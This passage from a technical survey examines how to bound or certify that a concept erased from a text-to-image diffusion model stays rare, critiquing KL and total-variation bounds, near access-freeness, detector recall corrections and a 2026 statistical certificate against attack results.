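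The last step of the proof assumes that the ideal representation never produces a dog. An example in the appendix shows why that can fail. Xiong and colleagues erased "tree" and gave the model the prompt "a road". The prompt doesn't mention trees, but the model drew them anyway, because it associates roads with trees. The correct bound is

probability given e′ ≤ probability given the ideal + λ(ξ + δ‖Δe‖)

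which has the same form as TEA's, with a neutral rate and a distance term. To handle such cases, Xiong and colleagues add an optional step that runs a detector on the finished image and, if it finds the concept, generates the image again with a stronger edit. That step worked for the road, but it relies on the detector, not the theorem.

The theorem gives no values for λ or ξ, and both would need to be very small for the bound to be useful. Suppose the original model almost always draws a dog for some prompt and almost never draws one for the same prompt without the dog, and let r be the distance between the two prompts' representations. If a single λ applies across the whole region, it must be at least about 1/r. Keeping the distance term to 1% would then require e′ to be within 0.01r of the ideal representation. Xiong and colleagues justify assuming a small ξ by citing how rarely the erased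 objects appeared in their images, but that is the outcome the bound is meant to guarantee.

As with TEA, the measured results are much better than the theorem guarantees. Without the image check, 4 of 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts recovered an erased object, compared with 15 for MACE.

A developer could replace the unknown λ with a known quantity by adding random noise to the text vectors. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, two representations a distance r apart give image distributions with a TV of at most

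2Φ(r / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any generator. At r = σ/10, the limit is about 0.04. The noise would also remove the problem that TV is 1 for any two text representations that are not identical. Neither TEA nor Semantic Surgery adds such noise, and the amount needed for a tight bound might ruin the images.

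## Can a bound come from the model's own probabilities rather than a classifier?

A stochastic image sampler already adds random noise at nearly every denoising step, so a developer can bound the total variation distance without adding noise to the text vectors. The bound comes from the model's own noise predictions and doesn't require a discriminator.

### Comparing two denoising runs

The calculation starts from a single step of the standard sampler, as George, Murata and colleagues (2026) set it out in *TILDE*. Let z_t be the unfinished image at step t, in the compressed form that the decoder later turns into pixels. Given z_t and a prompt y, the sampler draws z_{t−1} from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ_t² in every coordinate and mean

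μ(z_t, y) = (1/√α_t) × [ z_t − β_t ε(z_t, y, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) ]

Here ε is the network's prediction of the noise, β_t is the variance of the noise that training adds at step t, α_t = 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to step t. Only ε depends on the prompt.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ_t². For a concept prompt y₁ and a neutral prompt y₀, one step therefore contributes

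w_t ‖ε(z_t, y₁, t) − ε(z_t, y₀, t)‖², with w_t = β_t² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t))

The KL divergence between the two complete runs is the sum of these contributions, averaged over runs that use the concept prompt. Runs with either prompt start from the same noise distribution, so the start adds nothing to the sum. The finished image is only the last stage of a run, and discarding the earlier stages can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the images is at most the sum.

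To apply this to "a photo of a dog", a tester runs the edited model on that prompt and, at every step, also computes what the network would have predicted for "a photo of an object". If the predictions always agree, the two prompts produce the same distribution of images. The bound covers one concept prompt at a time, whereas a discriminator's accuracy is an average over many. For a set of prompts, the average of the bounds over matched pairs is also a valid bound.

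### From KL to a probability

Pinsker's inequality turns the sum into a limit on TV. With natural logarithms,

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 means the total variation distance is at most 0.1. A KL divergence of 2 only bounds the distance by 1, the largest value it can take, so the bound is uninformative.

As with mutual information, applying the KL limit directly to a concept detector's outputs gives a tighter bound than first converting the limit to TV. The last column shows this tighter bound for a neutral prompt that produces a dog 1% of the time.

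| KL | TV limit from Pinsker | Dogs allowed, using TV | Dogs allowed, using KL directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 11% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51% | 22% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 58% |

### Why the sum is hard to keep small

Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a 512 × 512 image as 16,384 numbers. With its usual schedule of 1,000 steps and σ_t² = β_t, the weights w_t add up to about 6.5. To keep the KL at 0.02, the two noise predictions could differ by only about 0.0004 per number (root mean square), while the noise itself has a standard deviation of 1. Every difference counts toward the total, even one that later steps would smooth away.

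Classifier-free guidance makes this harder. It multiplies the difference between two prompts' predictions by the guidance weight, so the squared difference is multiplied by the square of the weight, which is about 56 at a weight of 7.5. If the runs were otherwise unchanged, a KL of 0.02 would become 1.1, and the limit on TV would rise from 0.1 to 0.75.

The average over runs also has to be estimated from a sample, and a few runs can dominate it. If one run in 1,000 contributes a total of 1,000 and the rest contribute almost nothing, the true KL is about 1, but a tester who makes 500 runs has a 61% chance of seeing none of the large totals. One remedy is to set a cap c and count the share s of runs whose total exceeds it. TV is then at most s + √(2c), and ordinary sampling statistics give a confidence limit on s. (The proof compares both prompts with a run that follows the neutral prompt until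 the total would pass the cap, then switches to the concept prompt.) With c = 0.02, this bound on TV is at least 0.2, twice the bound that a KL of 0.02 would give.

The argument fails for deterministic samplers. Flow models such as FLUX usually add no noise after the start, so σ_t is zero and any disagreement between the predictions makes the sum infinite. The images might still have similar distributions, but this calculation can't show it. The standard stochastic sampler also usually adds no noise at its last step, so a developer would have to add a little noise there or use the same prompt for both runs at that step. A guarantee for the modified sampler would not cover someone who runs the same weights with a different sampler.

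### A related number for real erased models

It is unclear whether anyone has published this sum for concept and neutral prompts. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) estimated a related number that compares two models given the same prompt. One model had undergone erasure, and the other, the "retain-only" model, had never trained on the erased style. They added the KL divergences in both directions and called the result FADE, which is unrelated to the erasure method of the same name.

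Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images in 50 artistic styles, both with the styles to be erased and without them (the retain-only models). For Van Gogh, the unedited model scored 108.2 against the retain-only model, where a higher score means the two are further apart. ESD raised the score to 209.4, even though a style classifier no longer recognised Van Gogh in any of the images. Cho and colleagues explain that retain-only models respond to "Van Gogh" with a consistent but wrong style, while ESD produces images with hardly any style.

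Two retain-only models that differed only in their random seeds scored 1.92 against each other. Even if that figure were exact, Pinsker's inequality would guarantee only that TV is at most about 0.69, which is too weak to certify erasure although neither model had seen the style. The figure is also approximate, because Cho and colleagues estimate likelihoods from denoising errors and assume that the estimates are off by a similar amount for both models.

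### Training on the distance without bounding it

Many erasure methods minimise something close to the KL sum. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the common form of the loss:

‖ε_new(z_t, concept) − ε_old(z_t, substitute)‖²

One approach compares the edited model's response to the concept with the original model's response to a substitute. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives a loss of this kind from a KL divergence. Its substitute is a broader "anchor" concept, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat".

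If the loss had the weights w_t and a tester measured it on the edited model's own runs, a low value would bound the concept's probability relative to how often the original model draws the concept when given the substitute. But training only tries to reduce the loss, and none of these papers reports a certified final value. After George and colleagues used Kumari and colleagues' method to erase four everyday objects, a model that answers questions about images still found the object in 39% of cases on average.

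AEGIS adds a proposition about the same loss. Let Δ be the squared distance between the original model's predictions for the concept and the substitute at the noisiest step. If training brings the loss down to δ, which is less than Δ, then the edited model's prediction for the concept has moved by a squared distance of at least

(√Δ − √δ)²

This follows from the triangle inequality. If the new prediction is close to the substitute, and the substitute was far from the old prediction, then the new prediction is far from the old one. As worded, though, the condition limits the average loss over all steps, while the conclusion is about a single step. An edit that matched the substitute perfectly at 999 of 1,000 steps would meet the condition with δ = Δ/1,000 even if it left the prediction at the remaining, noisiest step unchanged.

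Even if that problem were fixed, a lower bound on the distance moved would be weak evidence of erasure, as it was for the double-projection edit. The proposition also covers only the prompt used in training. When Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" moved substantially, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" moved little. Their own method, which searches for a better substitute, did make attacks less successful.

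### The conditions in TRACE

Carter claims a stronger result in *TRACE*. Theorem 3.1 assumes that the edited matrices W_K and W_V give "dog" the same key and value as a neutral word in every cross-attention layer. From this, Carter concludes that for any prompt containing "dog", the edited model's images have exactly the same distribution as the original model's images when the neutral word replaces "dog".

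The theorem is false as stated. Setting every W_K and W_V to zero satisfies the condition, but the resulting model ignores all text, so it can't reproduce the original model's images of "an object in a park". The conclusion would follow if the edit also gave "dog" the neutral word's original key and value and left the keys and values of every other vector in the prompt unchanged, and if the text encoder put no information about the dog into the vectors of neighbouring words. Stable Diffusion's text encoder does put such information there.

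The final TRACE model may not satisfy even the stated condition, because Carter scales down the closed-form edit by a factor chosen on a validation set and then fine-tunes the model. In his tests, a detector still found nudity in 2% of images generated from explicit prompts.

Theorem 3.3 is a KL bound, but it concerns the preservation of unrelated images. Carter assumes that changing the weights by an amount ‖Δθ‖ changes the noise predictions by at most L‖Δθ‖, and states without proof that

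KL(original ‖ edited) ≤ L‖Δθ‖

The calculation for denoising runs gives a different bound, L²‖Δθ‖² multiplied by the sum of the weights w_t. If the weights add up to 6.5, this bound implies Carter's version only for edits with L‖Δθ‖ below about 0.15.

A bigger problem is that the assumption treats all prompts the same, so the inequality also has to hold for dog prompts. An edit that takes a prompt from 99% dogs to 1% has a KL of at least 4.5, so L‖Δθ‖ must be at least 4.5 too. The bound for unrelated prompts is then also at least 4.5, which is too weak to show that they are preserved. A useful version would need a smaller constant for unrelated prompts than for dog prompts, and TRACE doesn't provide one.

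### Near access-freeness

A KL divergence limits the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities. Limiting the largest ratio gives a much stronger guarantee for rare events. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed such a guarantee to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. For each work C, they take a "safe" model that trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every event E,

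p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E | x)

With k = 1, the model can produce a near-copy of C at most twice as often as a model that was not trained on C. The table compares this with the additive bound from TV and the direct use of KL. The reference rate is the safe model's for near access-freeness and the neutral prompt's for the other two.

| Reference rate | Limit if TV = 0.1 | Limit if KL = 0.02 | Limit if k = 1 |
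|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10% | 0.29% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11% | 3.6% | 2% |
| 30% | 40% | 39% | 60% |

Only the last column comes close to guaranteeing that a private individual's face will almost never appear. The additive bounds are tighter for concepts that the safe model often draws anyway.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data in half so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each. The combined model gives every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. It therefore rarely produces an image that one model has memorised, because the other model would almost never produce it. If T is the total variation distance between the two models for a prompt, the combined model satisfies the definition with 2^k = 1/(1 − T). At T = 0.5, for example, it copies at most twice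 as often as the safe model.

This construction doesn't carry over to most erased concepts. It requires keeping the protected material in one half of the training data, which is possible for a single photograph but not for thousands of pictures of dogs, so both models would learn to draw dogs. Vyas and colleagues say that C should be a single work and not an artist's whole output, because copyright doesn't protect style. A safe model for "dog" would need a training set with no dogs in it, and a developer who had that model could release it instead. The safe model's own rate of generating the concept also has to be low, and filtering the training data doesn't ensure that.

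Replacing the largest ratio with a KL divergence weakens the guarantee. Vyas and colleagues then need the log-ratio to stay close to its average with probability at least 1 − δ, and the bound includes an extra δ term. For a one-in-a-million event, a δ of 1% would dominate the bound.

### Copying within the rules

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user obtain a work verbatim. The definition protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but it guarantees nothing against a series of prompts, or against one prompt derived from a work's uncopyrightable ideas.

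The bound is weak against many prompts because the factors for independent outputs multiply. A factor of 2^k for one output becomes 2^(nk) for n outputs. If k = 1 and someone assembles a work from 100 outputs, the combined factor is 2^100, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

A single well-chosen prompt can also raise the probability that the safe model outputs C. Vyas and colleagues had already discussed an extreme case, in which the prompt contains the whole text of C and asks the model to print it. The safe model would comply, so the bound allows the protected model to comply too. They consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

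That is a reasonable answer for copyright, where the question is whether the model copied something it had seen, but it is less satisfactory for concept erasure. A prompt that describes a dog's body in detail without using the word "dog" might produce an image of a dog even from a model that had never seen one, and someone who wants no dogs would count that as a failure.

### The target in TILDE

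George and colleagues also start from the idea of a model trained from scratch without the concept. They call it the gold standard, but their method doesn't train one or prove that the edited model is close to it. The target of TILDE is the original model with the concept's images made less likely:

p_target(x | y) = p_old(x | y) × exp(−E(x)) / Z(y)

The "forget energy" E(x) is zero for images that show little sign of the concept and grows with the evidence for it. Z(y) makes the probabilities for prompt y add up to 1. George and colleagues prove that a target of this form has the smallest average KL divergence from the original model among all models whose average energy stays below a chosen limit.

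If every image of a dog had an energy of at least 1, a limit on the average energy would also cap the average probability of a dog. In practice, the method sets the strength of the penalty directly instead of fixing that limit in advance. The energy comes from CLIP's similarity score between the image and the concept's name, and it is zero when the score is below a threshold. A half-erased dog that scores below the threshold therefore gets no penalty.

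Because the target rescales each prompt separately, it can protect some prompts far better than others. With an energy of 9.2 for every dog and zero for everything else, the odds of a dog fall by a factor of about 9,800. A prompt that used to produce a dog in 99% of its images now does so in 1%, but a prompt that used to produce one in 99.99% still does so in about half. If a prompt produced only dogs, the rescaling would cancel the penalty and nothing would change.

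Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the trained model reaches this target exactly. At every step, the ratio of the new model's transition probability to the old one's must match a ratio of weights, which measure how much low-energy probability is still reachable from each unfinished image. These weights must also be equal for every starting noise, which is not true if some starting patterns favour dogs. George and colleagues say that the loss matches gradients, which doesn't establish the required ratios, and they don't claim that a loss of zero would produce the target.

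TILDE's measured results are good on average. A model that answers questions about images still found the erased concept in 3% of images for objects, 1% for characters and 12% for styles. For styles, the evaluation also compared the edited models with retain-only models, using a metric from Cho and colleagues that gives a perfect match a score of zero. TILDE had the lowest score of the eleven methods, but it was still 130, compared with 138 for UCE.

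## How can the remaining probability be measured with known confidence?

A tester can also estimate the generation probability directly by drawing prompts at random from Q, making one image from each with fresh noise, and counting how many images show the concept. This method needs no discriminator or neutral prompts, and the count gives an upper limit on the probability with known confidence. In practice, the difficulties are that the draws must be independent and that the detector will miss some images that show the concept.

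### Counting detections

If every image comes from a new random prompt, each one has the same chance p of a detection. The number of detections in n images then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest p that would still give a count as low as the observed one at least 5% of the time. If the tester finds no dogs at all, the limit solves

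(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The limit is roughly 3/n. For n = 500, it is 0.6%, the figure given earlier for FADE's 500 object images, in which Fu and colleagues detected nothing. Showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a detection, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

Hoeffding's inequality gives another limit. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin that the tester has to add to the observed average:

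ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The inequality is more general than the binomial limit because the values need not be yes-or-no results or have the same distribution. But its margin is the same whether the observed rate is 0% or 50%, so it is looser than necessary when detections are rare. The table compares the two limits for 500 images at 95% confidence.

| Detections in 500 images | Binomial limit | Hoeffding limit |
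|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 7.5% |

Both limits assume that the tester chose the number of images and the detector's threshold in advance. If the tester keeps adding images until the result looks good, the confidence is lower than 95%.

Direct counting needs far fewer images than testing a discriminator's accuracy. A tester can bound the probability at 2% with 149 images if there are no detections. A TV of 0.02 corresponds to an accuracy of 51%, so a tester using a discriminator must distinguish 51% from 50% to get the same figure. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point takes about 6,800 images. A test that is wrong at most 5% of the time, whether the true accuracy is 50% or 51%, takes about 27,000. Even then, there might be a better discriminator than the one tested.

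### Why the prompts have to be independent

Suppose a tester makes 50 images from each of ten random prompts and finds no dogs. If each prompt either always or never produces a dog, the 49 extra images per prompt add no information. The tester then has only ten independent draws, and the 95% upper limit on the probability of a dog is 26%, not the 0.6% that 500 independent draws would give.

The same problem arose in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to compare 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of 82 scientific papers. Because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, the study computed confidence intervals by resampling whole papers rather than single pairs. For concept erasure, the equivalent is to treat each prompt as one unit, however many images are generated from it.

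With a fixed number of images, the safest plan is to make one per prompt. This requires many prompts, but Q can be a language model with fixed instructions and settings, so that each fresh run is an independent draw from Q. Asking once for a list of 500 varied prompts doesn't give independent draws, because each prompt depends on the earlier ones.

### Correcting for missed detections

The count is a limit on what the detector reports, and the detector makes two kinds of error. Its recall is the share of images showing the concept that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other images that it flags. Together they give

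detected rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The last term can't be negative, so

true rate ≤ detected rate / recall

A detected rate of at most 1% and a recall of 80% limit the true rate to 1.25%, as before. But recall is itself an estimate. Suppose people label 100 images that show dogs and the detector finds 80 of them. At 97.5% confidence, its recall is at least 71%. If the 1% limit on the detected rate also holds at 97.5% confidence, the true rate is at most 1.4% at 95% confidence.

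A tester who also knows the false-alarm rate can subtract it:

true rate = (detected rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this 1978 formula to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper's confidence interval includes the uncertainty in all three measured rates, so it can be wide even when the test set is unlimited. With a recall of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 30% and a detected rate of 30%, the corrected rate is zero, since false alarms would account for every detection. In that case, a tester needs about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

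With fewer labels, the corrected estimate may be too uncertain to support a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the correction to a difference between two versions of a language-model test, using 48 labelled examples for each. The estimated difference fell from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. More labels would narrow the interval, but the correction would still depend on the judge having the same error rates on the labelled examples and the test set.

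### Recall on the erased model's own images

That assumption is doubtful for image detectors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested several popular detectors on photographs and other real images, and on images from an unedited Stable Diffusion model. Q16 classifies harmful images in general, and ResNet-50 is the standard object classifier in many erasure papers. The last column shows the limit on the true rate if the detected rate is 1% and recall is the same as on the generated images.

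| Detector and concept | Recall on real images | Recall on generated images | Limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, nudity | 49.9% | 56.9% | 1.8% |
| Q16, nudity | 38.7% | 5.8% | 17% |
| ResNet-50, parachute | 98.0% | 70.2% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, church | 74.0% | 75.8% | 1.3% |

Recall doesn't always fall on generated images, but a tester can't know in advance whether it will. A tester who used Q16's recall on real images would calculate a limit of 2.6% instead of 17%. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested safety classifiers on about 10,000 real and generated images and also found that they were less effective on generated ones. It attributes this to differences in image quality, style and layout.

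These figures don't cover erased models, whose images may differ again. A half-erased parachute could be harder to recognise than one from the original model. Some evidence suggests that the rate of false alarms changes too. In Liu and colleagues' tests, NudeNet's precision and recall on generated images imply that it flagged about 0.2% of the harmless ones. But in *VisualErase* (2026), it flagged 19.5% and 30.5% of an erased model's images under two attacks, although a stricter check found no recognisable nudity in any of them. The false alarms included armour, puppets and blurred patches.

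Part of that gap comes from the choice of threshold and what counts as nudity. On the same images from the unedited FLUX model, Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 67.9% and LlavaGuard 11.5%. Researchers often respond to false alarms by making the detector stricter. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 for this reason, and the stricter check in *VisualErase* favors precision. But a stricter threshold also misses more images that do contain nudity, and those misses can make an upper bound false, whereas false alarms only make it looser.

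The detector's recall has to be measured on the erased model's own images, at the threshold used in the test, but successful erasure leaves few images that show the concept. If 1% of images show a dog, people would have to look through about 10,000 to find 100 dogs. Checking only the images the detector flagged wouldn't work, because the dogs it missed are all in the unflagged ones. Attacks could produce more dogs, but recall on those may be higher or lower than on the dogs that ordinary prompts produce.

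A tester can avoid estimating recall by checking a random sample of the unflagged images:

true rate ≤ detected rate + share of unflagged images that show the concept

If a person finds no dogs in 500 random unflagged images, then at most 0.7% of unflagged images show a dog, with 97.5% confidence. If the detected rate is at most 1%, also with 97.5% confidence, then the true rate is at most 1.7% with 95% confidence. This calculation relies on the person recognising half-erased dogs, but it doesn't assume that the detector's recall on one set of images also holds on another.

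### How the 2026 certificate works

Mansi and colleagues published a more elaborate statistical certificate in September 2026. Instead of testing only typed prompts, they also test text embeddings close to them, where an erased concept might survive. For each concept, they start from 600 prompts that ask for it and proceed as follows:

1. They move the prompt's embedding a random distance along a fixed direction. The direction comes from a "probe", a linear classifier trained to separate concept prompts from unrelated ones. They call this step steering.
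2. A second classifier decides whether the steered embedding still expresses the concept. If not, they record a steering failure and make no image.
3. Otherwise, the erased model makes an image from the embedding.
4. A third classifier decides whether the image shows the concept.

All three classifiers are logistic regressions. The first two use the average of a prompt's token vectors, and the third uses CLIP's representation of the image.

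The theorem begins by splitting the probability of the concept in two:

P(concept in image) ≤ P(steering fails) + P(concept in image, given that steering succeeds)

This counts every steering failure as though it had produced the concept, since no image exists to show otherwise. Neither probability on the right is directly observable, because both classifiers make mistakes. The certificate therefore adds each classifier's measured error rate. The four lemmas that follow Hoeffding's inequality apply it to the rate of steering failures, the rate of flagged images and the two error rates, giving each a margin. Theorem 1 adds everything up:

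bound = steering failures + flagged images + two classifier errors + four margins

The bound can be wrong only if at least one of the margins fails. Mansi and colleagues set the margins' failure probabilities to 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.4%, which add up to 1%, so the bound holds with 99% confidence.

A margin of 0.005 for the steering failures and the embedding classifier's error requires ln(1000) / (2 × 0.005²), or 138,156, embeddings. A margin of 0.015 for the flagged images and the image classifier's error requires about 12,270 images. The image margins are wider because making an image takes much more computation than steering an embedding.

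The worked example is an unedited SDXL-Turbo model, tested for violence.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Steering failures | 0.268 |
| Flagged images | 0.158 |
| Error of the embedding classifier | 0.134 |
| Error of the image classifier | 0.137 |
| Four margins | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.737 |

The first two terms add up to 0.426 and the rest to 0.311, so the probability of violence is at most 73.7%, with 99% confidence. Mansi and colleagues call this bound loose, which they expect for a model with nothing erased.

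But most of the total has nothing to do with erasure. Only 0.158 comes from images where the classifier found violence. If the model returned a grey rectangle every time and the other terms stayed the same, the bound would still be 57.9%.

The theorem bounds the chance that the model draws the concept from a randomly steered embedding, which can be measured without the text stage. A tester could make an image from every steered embedding, including those the classifier reports as steering failures, and leave steering failures and the embedding classifier's error out of the bound. If the image classifier still flagged 15.8% of the images, the bound would fall from 73.7% to 32.5%.

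### Certificates compared with attacks

In the experiment described earlier, longer searches raised the attack success rate against UCE from 0% to 65%. Mansi and colleagues found nearly the same rise, from 0% to 60%, against TraSCE, which steers the denoising process without retraining the model. Across five random seeds, the results varied more as the search budget grew, and at the largest budget the highest rate among the seeds was 80% for both methods. A certificate avoids this dependence on search length because it describes a fixed distribution.

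They then computed certificates for six erasure methods on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, covering ten artistic styles, ten celebrities and three categories of harmful content (hate, sexual content and violence). The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE, the concept ablation of Kumari and colleagues (CA), SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the concept, and CoGFD, which separates the concept's features from others. The table gives the results for SD-Turbo. In each cell, the first number is the highest success rate among three attacks and the second is the certificate, both averaged over the concepts in the category.

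| Method | Styles | Harmful content | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 38.4% / 39.5% | 27.9% / 28.9% | 6.9% / 10.5% |
| ESD | 60.0% / 63.7% | 19.4% / 20.8% | 40.0% / 55.2% |
| MACE | 50.2% / 42.7% | 25.0% / 21.9% | 15.0% / 53.6% |
| SSD | 38.3% / 54.6% | 46.7% / 71.1% | 13.3% / 65.2% |
| UCE | 2.5% / 5.1% | 48.3% / 49.2% | 3.4% / 5.3% |
| CoGFD | 5.4% / 8.2% | 18.9% / 19.5% | 8.6% / 9.5% |

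Across both models, the certificate was higher than every attack in 32 of 36 cases. The exceptions were MACE for styles and harmful content on SD-Turbo, MACE for harmful content on SDXL-Turbo, and CoGFD for styles on SDXL-Turbo, where an attack exceeded the certificate by only 0.2 percentage points. Computing a certificate took about 25 minutes per concept on one GPU, compared with 114 minutes for P4D, the slowest attack.

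Mansi and colleagues interpret the gaps as leakage that the attacks missed. The largest gap is for celebrities erased with SSD, where the certificate is 65.2% and no attack succeeded more than 13.3% of the time. But an upper bound of 65.2% doesn't show that the model draws the celebrity that often, or at all. As in the violence example, much of the total could come from steering failures and classifier errors. Without a breakdown for each case, we can learn little about the model from the gap. The 32 out of 36 result isn't a measure of quality either, since a certificate that was always 100% would be at least as high as every attack.

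The confidence also applies to each certificate separately. Each figure for styles or celebrities averages ten certificates, and the chance that all ten hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

### An average over chosen embeddings

Mansi and colleagues' formal definition bounds an average over a chosen distribution of embeddings and over the sampler's noise, so some embeddings could still produce the concept every time. An attack's success rate can therefore exceed the certified bound without contradicting it. The definition is weaker than their statement that the bound "holds uniformly over the concept neighbourhood", which sounds like a limit for every embedding in it.

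The chosen distribution is narrow. SDXL-Turbo represents a prompt by 77 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or about 158,000 in all. Steering moves each of the 600 prompts along one direction in that space, so the certificate covers only 600 short line segments. An erased concept may well survive in directions that the probe didn't find.

Mansi and colleagues choose steering distances near the point where the embedding classifier's output changes. Borderline embeddings are a sensible place to look for leaks, but the concept is presumably weaker there than in the original prompts, so a model might draw a dog less often from one of them than from "a photo of a dog". The certificate is therefore neither a worst case over the neighbourhood nor an average over the prompts people type.

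### How many independent draws?

The 138,156 embeddings come from 600 prompts, about 230 from each, and the images come from the same prompts, about 20 from each. Mansi and colleagues defend this by noting that Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the draws to come from different prompts. Each steering distance is a new random draw, as is the noise for each image.

The argument is correct if the guarantee covers only the 600 prompts. Given those prompts, the draws are independent, and the certificate bounds the average over their neighbourhoods. It doesn't extend to other prompts for the same concept, because 230 steered versions of one prompt provide almost no information about a prompt outside the list.

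For the bound to cover new prompts from the same source, the tester has to treat each prompt as one unit and apply Hoeffding's inequality to 600 averages, one per prompt. This raises the margins from 0.005 to 0.076 and from 0.015 to 0.068, and the sum of the four margins from 0.04 to 0.29. In the violence example, which uses 714 prompts, the bound would rise from 73.7% to 96%. For styles erased from SD-Turbo with UCE, the average certificate would rise from 5.1% to about 30%.

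The number of independent prompts may be even lower than 600. For celebrities, Mansi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, write variations of the template "An image of [name]". If it wrote them in batches, they are not independent draws.

Much of the extra width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives no tighter bound when detections are rare. With one image from each of 600 independent prompts and no detections, the binomial upper limit at 99% confidence would be 0.8%, before any correction for recall.

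### Classifier errors may not carry over

Adding a classifier's error rate to the detected rate is valid if both rates were measured on the same kind of input. Otherwise, the sum can be too low. Suppose half the validation images are violent and half are harmless, and the classifier misses 27.4% of the violent ones but never flags a harmless one. Its error rate is 13.7%, as in the worked example. If a model produced violence every time, a classifier that performed as it did in validation would flag 72.6% of the images. Adding 13.7 points would give only 86.3%. Dividing by the classifier's recall of 72.6% would give the correct 100%.

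For a well-erased model, the error allowance is usually too large instead. If the same classifier flags 1% of the images, adding its error gives 14.7%, while dividing by its recall gives 1.4%. Division is safer when violence is common and tighter when it is rare, and it assumes only that the classifier's recall stays the same.

The image classifier's recall may also change if erasure leaves odd-looking traces of the concept. Mansi and colleagues don't say whether they validated the classifier on images from the original model or from the erased ones. If they used the original model's, the certificate doesn't account for the half-erased images that make erasure hard to verify.

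Another problem with the embedding classifier is that Lemma 3 requires embeddings with known labels. A person can read a prompt and judge whether it is a request for violence, but can't judge a steered vector this way. If the labels come from the original prompts, they may be wrong for embeddings near the boundary, where Mansi and colleagues choose to test.

### Totals that look too low

The smallest certificates are hard to reconcile with the theorem. UCE's average certificates on SD-Turbo are 0.051 for styles and 0.053 for celebrities. The fixed margins account for 0.04 of each, which leaves 0.011 and 0.013 for steering failures, flagged images and both classifier errors combined.

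The paper's appendix gives average accuracies on SD-Turbo of 94.2% for the embedding classifier and 93.1% for the image classifier. The corresponding errors are 0.058 and 0.069, which sum to 0.127. Adding the margins, the total should be about 0.167 even if steering never failed and the classifier never flagged an image. Six of the 36 reported totals are below the equivalent figure for their model.

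If the two errors add up to at most 0.011 for styles and 0.013 for celebrities, they would have to add up to about 0.36 for harmful content for their sum to average 0.127 over the three categories. That is more than CoGFD's entire certificate for harmful content on SD-Turbo, which is 0.195. The figures could still be right if the image classifier was retrained for each erased model and became much more accurate.

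They would also make sense if the reported totals left out the classifier errors, but the appendix doesn't make clear whether they did. If the errors are missing, adding back their average values would raise UCE's certificate for styles from 5.1% to about 18%, even with the original margins.

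## What happens to a bound when an adversary chooses the prompt?

Most of the bounds so far are averages over a prompt distribution Q. An attacker who wants an image of a dog will instead search for prompts that produce one. How much of the bound still holds depends on how far the attacker's choices depart from Q.

### Changing the prompt distribution

Let g(y) be the probability that the edited model draws a dog for prompt y, and let b be the bound on the average of g over Q. Suppose an attacker uses another distribution Q′ that gives no prompt more than K times its weight in Q. Since g is never negative,

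Σ Q′(y) g(y) ≤ K × Σ Q(y) g(y) ≤ K × b

The theory of online learning limits adversaries in the same way. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) defines a distribution as σ-smooth if it gives no event more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution, so K is 1/σ. According to *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), every σ-smooth distribution on a list of n items is a mixture of uniform distributions over σn items. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, the attacker therefore does best by choosing uniformly among the 1,000/K worst ones. The table applies this to the earlier model in which ten prompts always produce a dog and the other 990 never do.

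| K | Attacker's best choice | Actual rate of dogs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1,000 prompts | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 100 prompts, including the ten bad ones | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | The ten bad prompts | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | One bad prompt | 100% | 1,000% |

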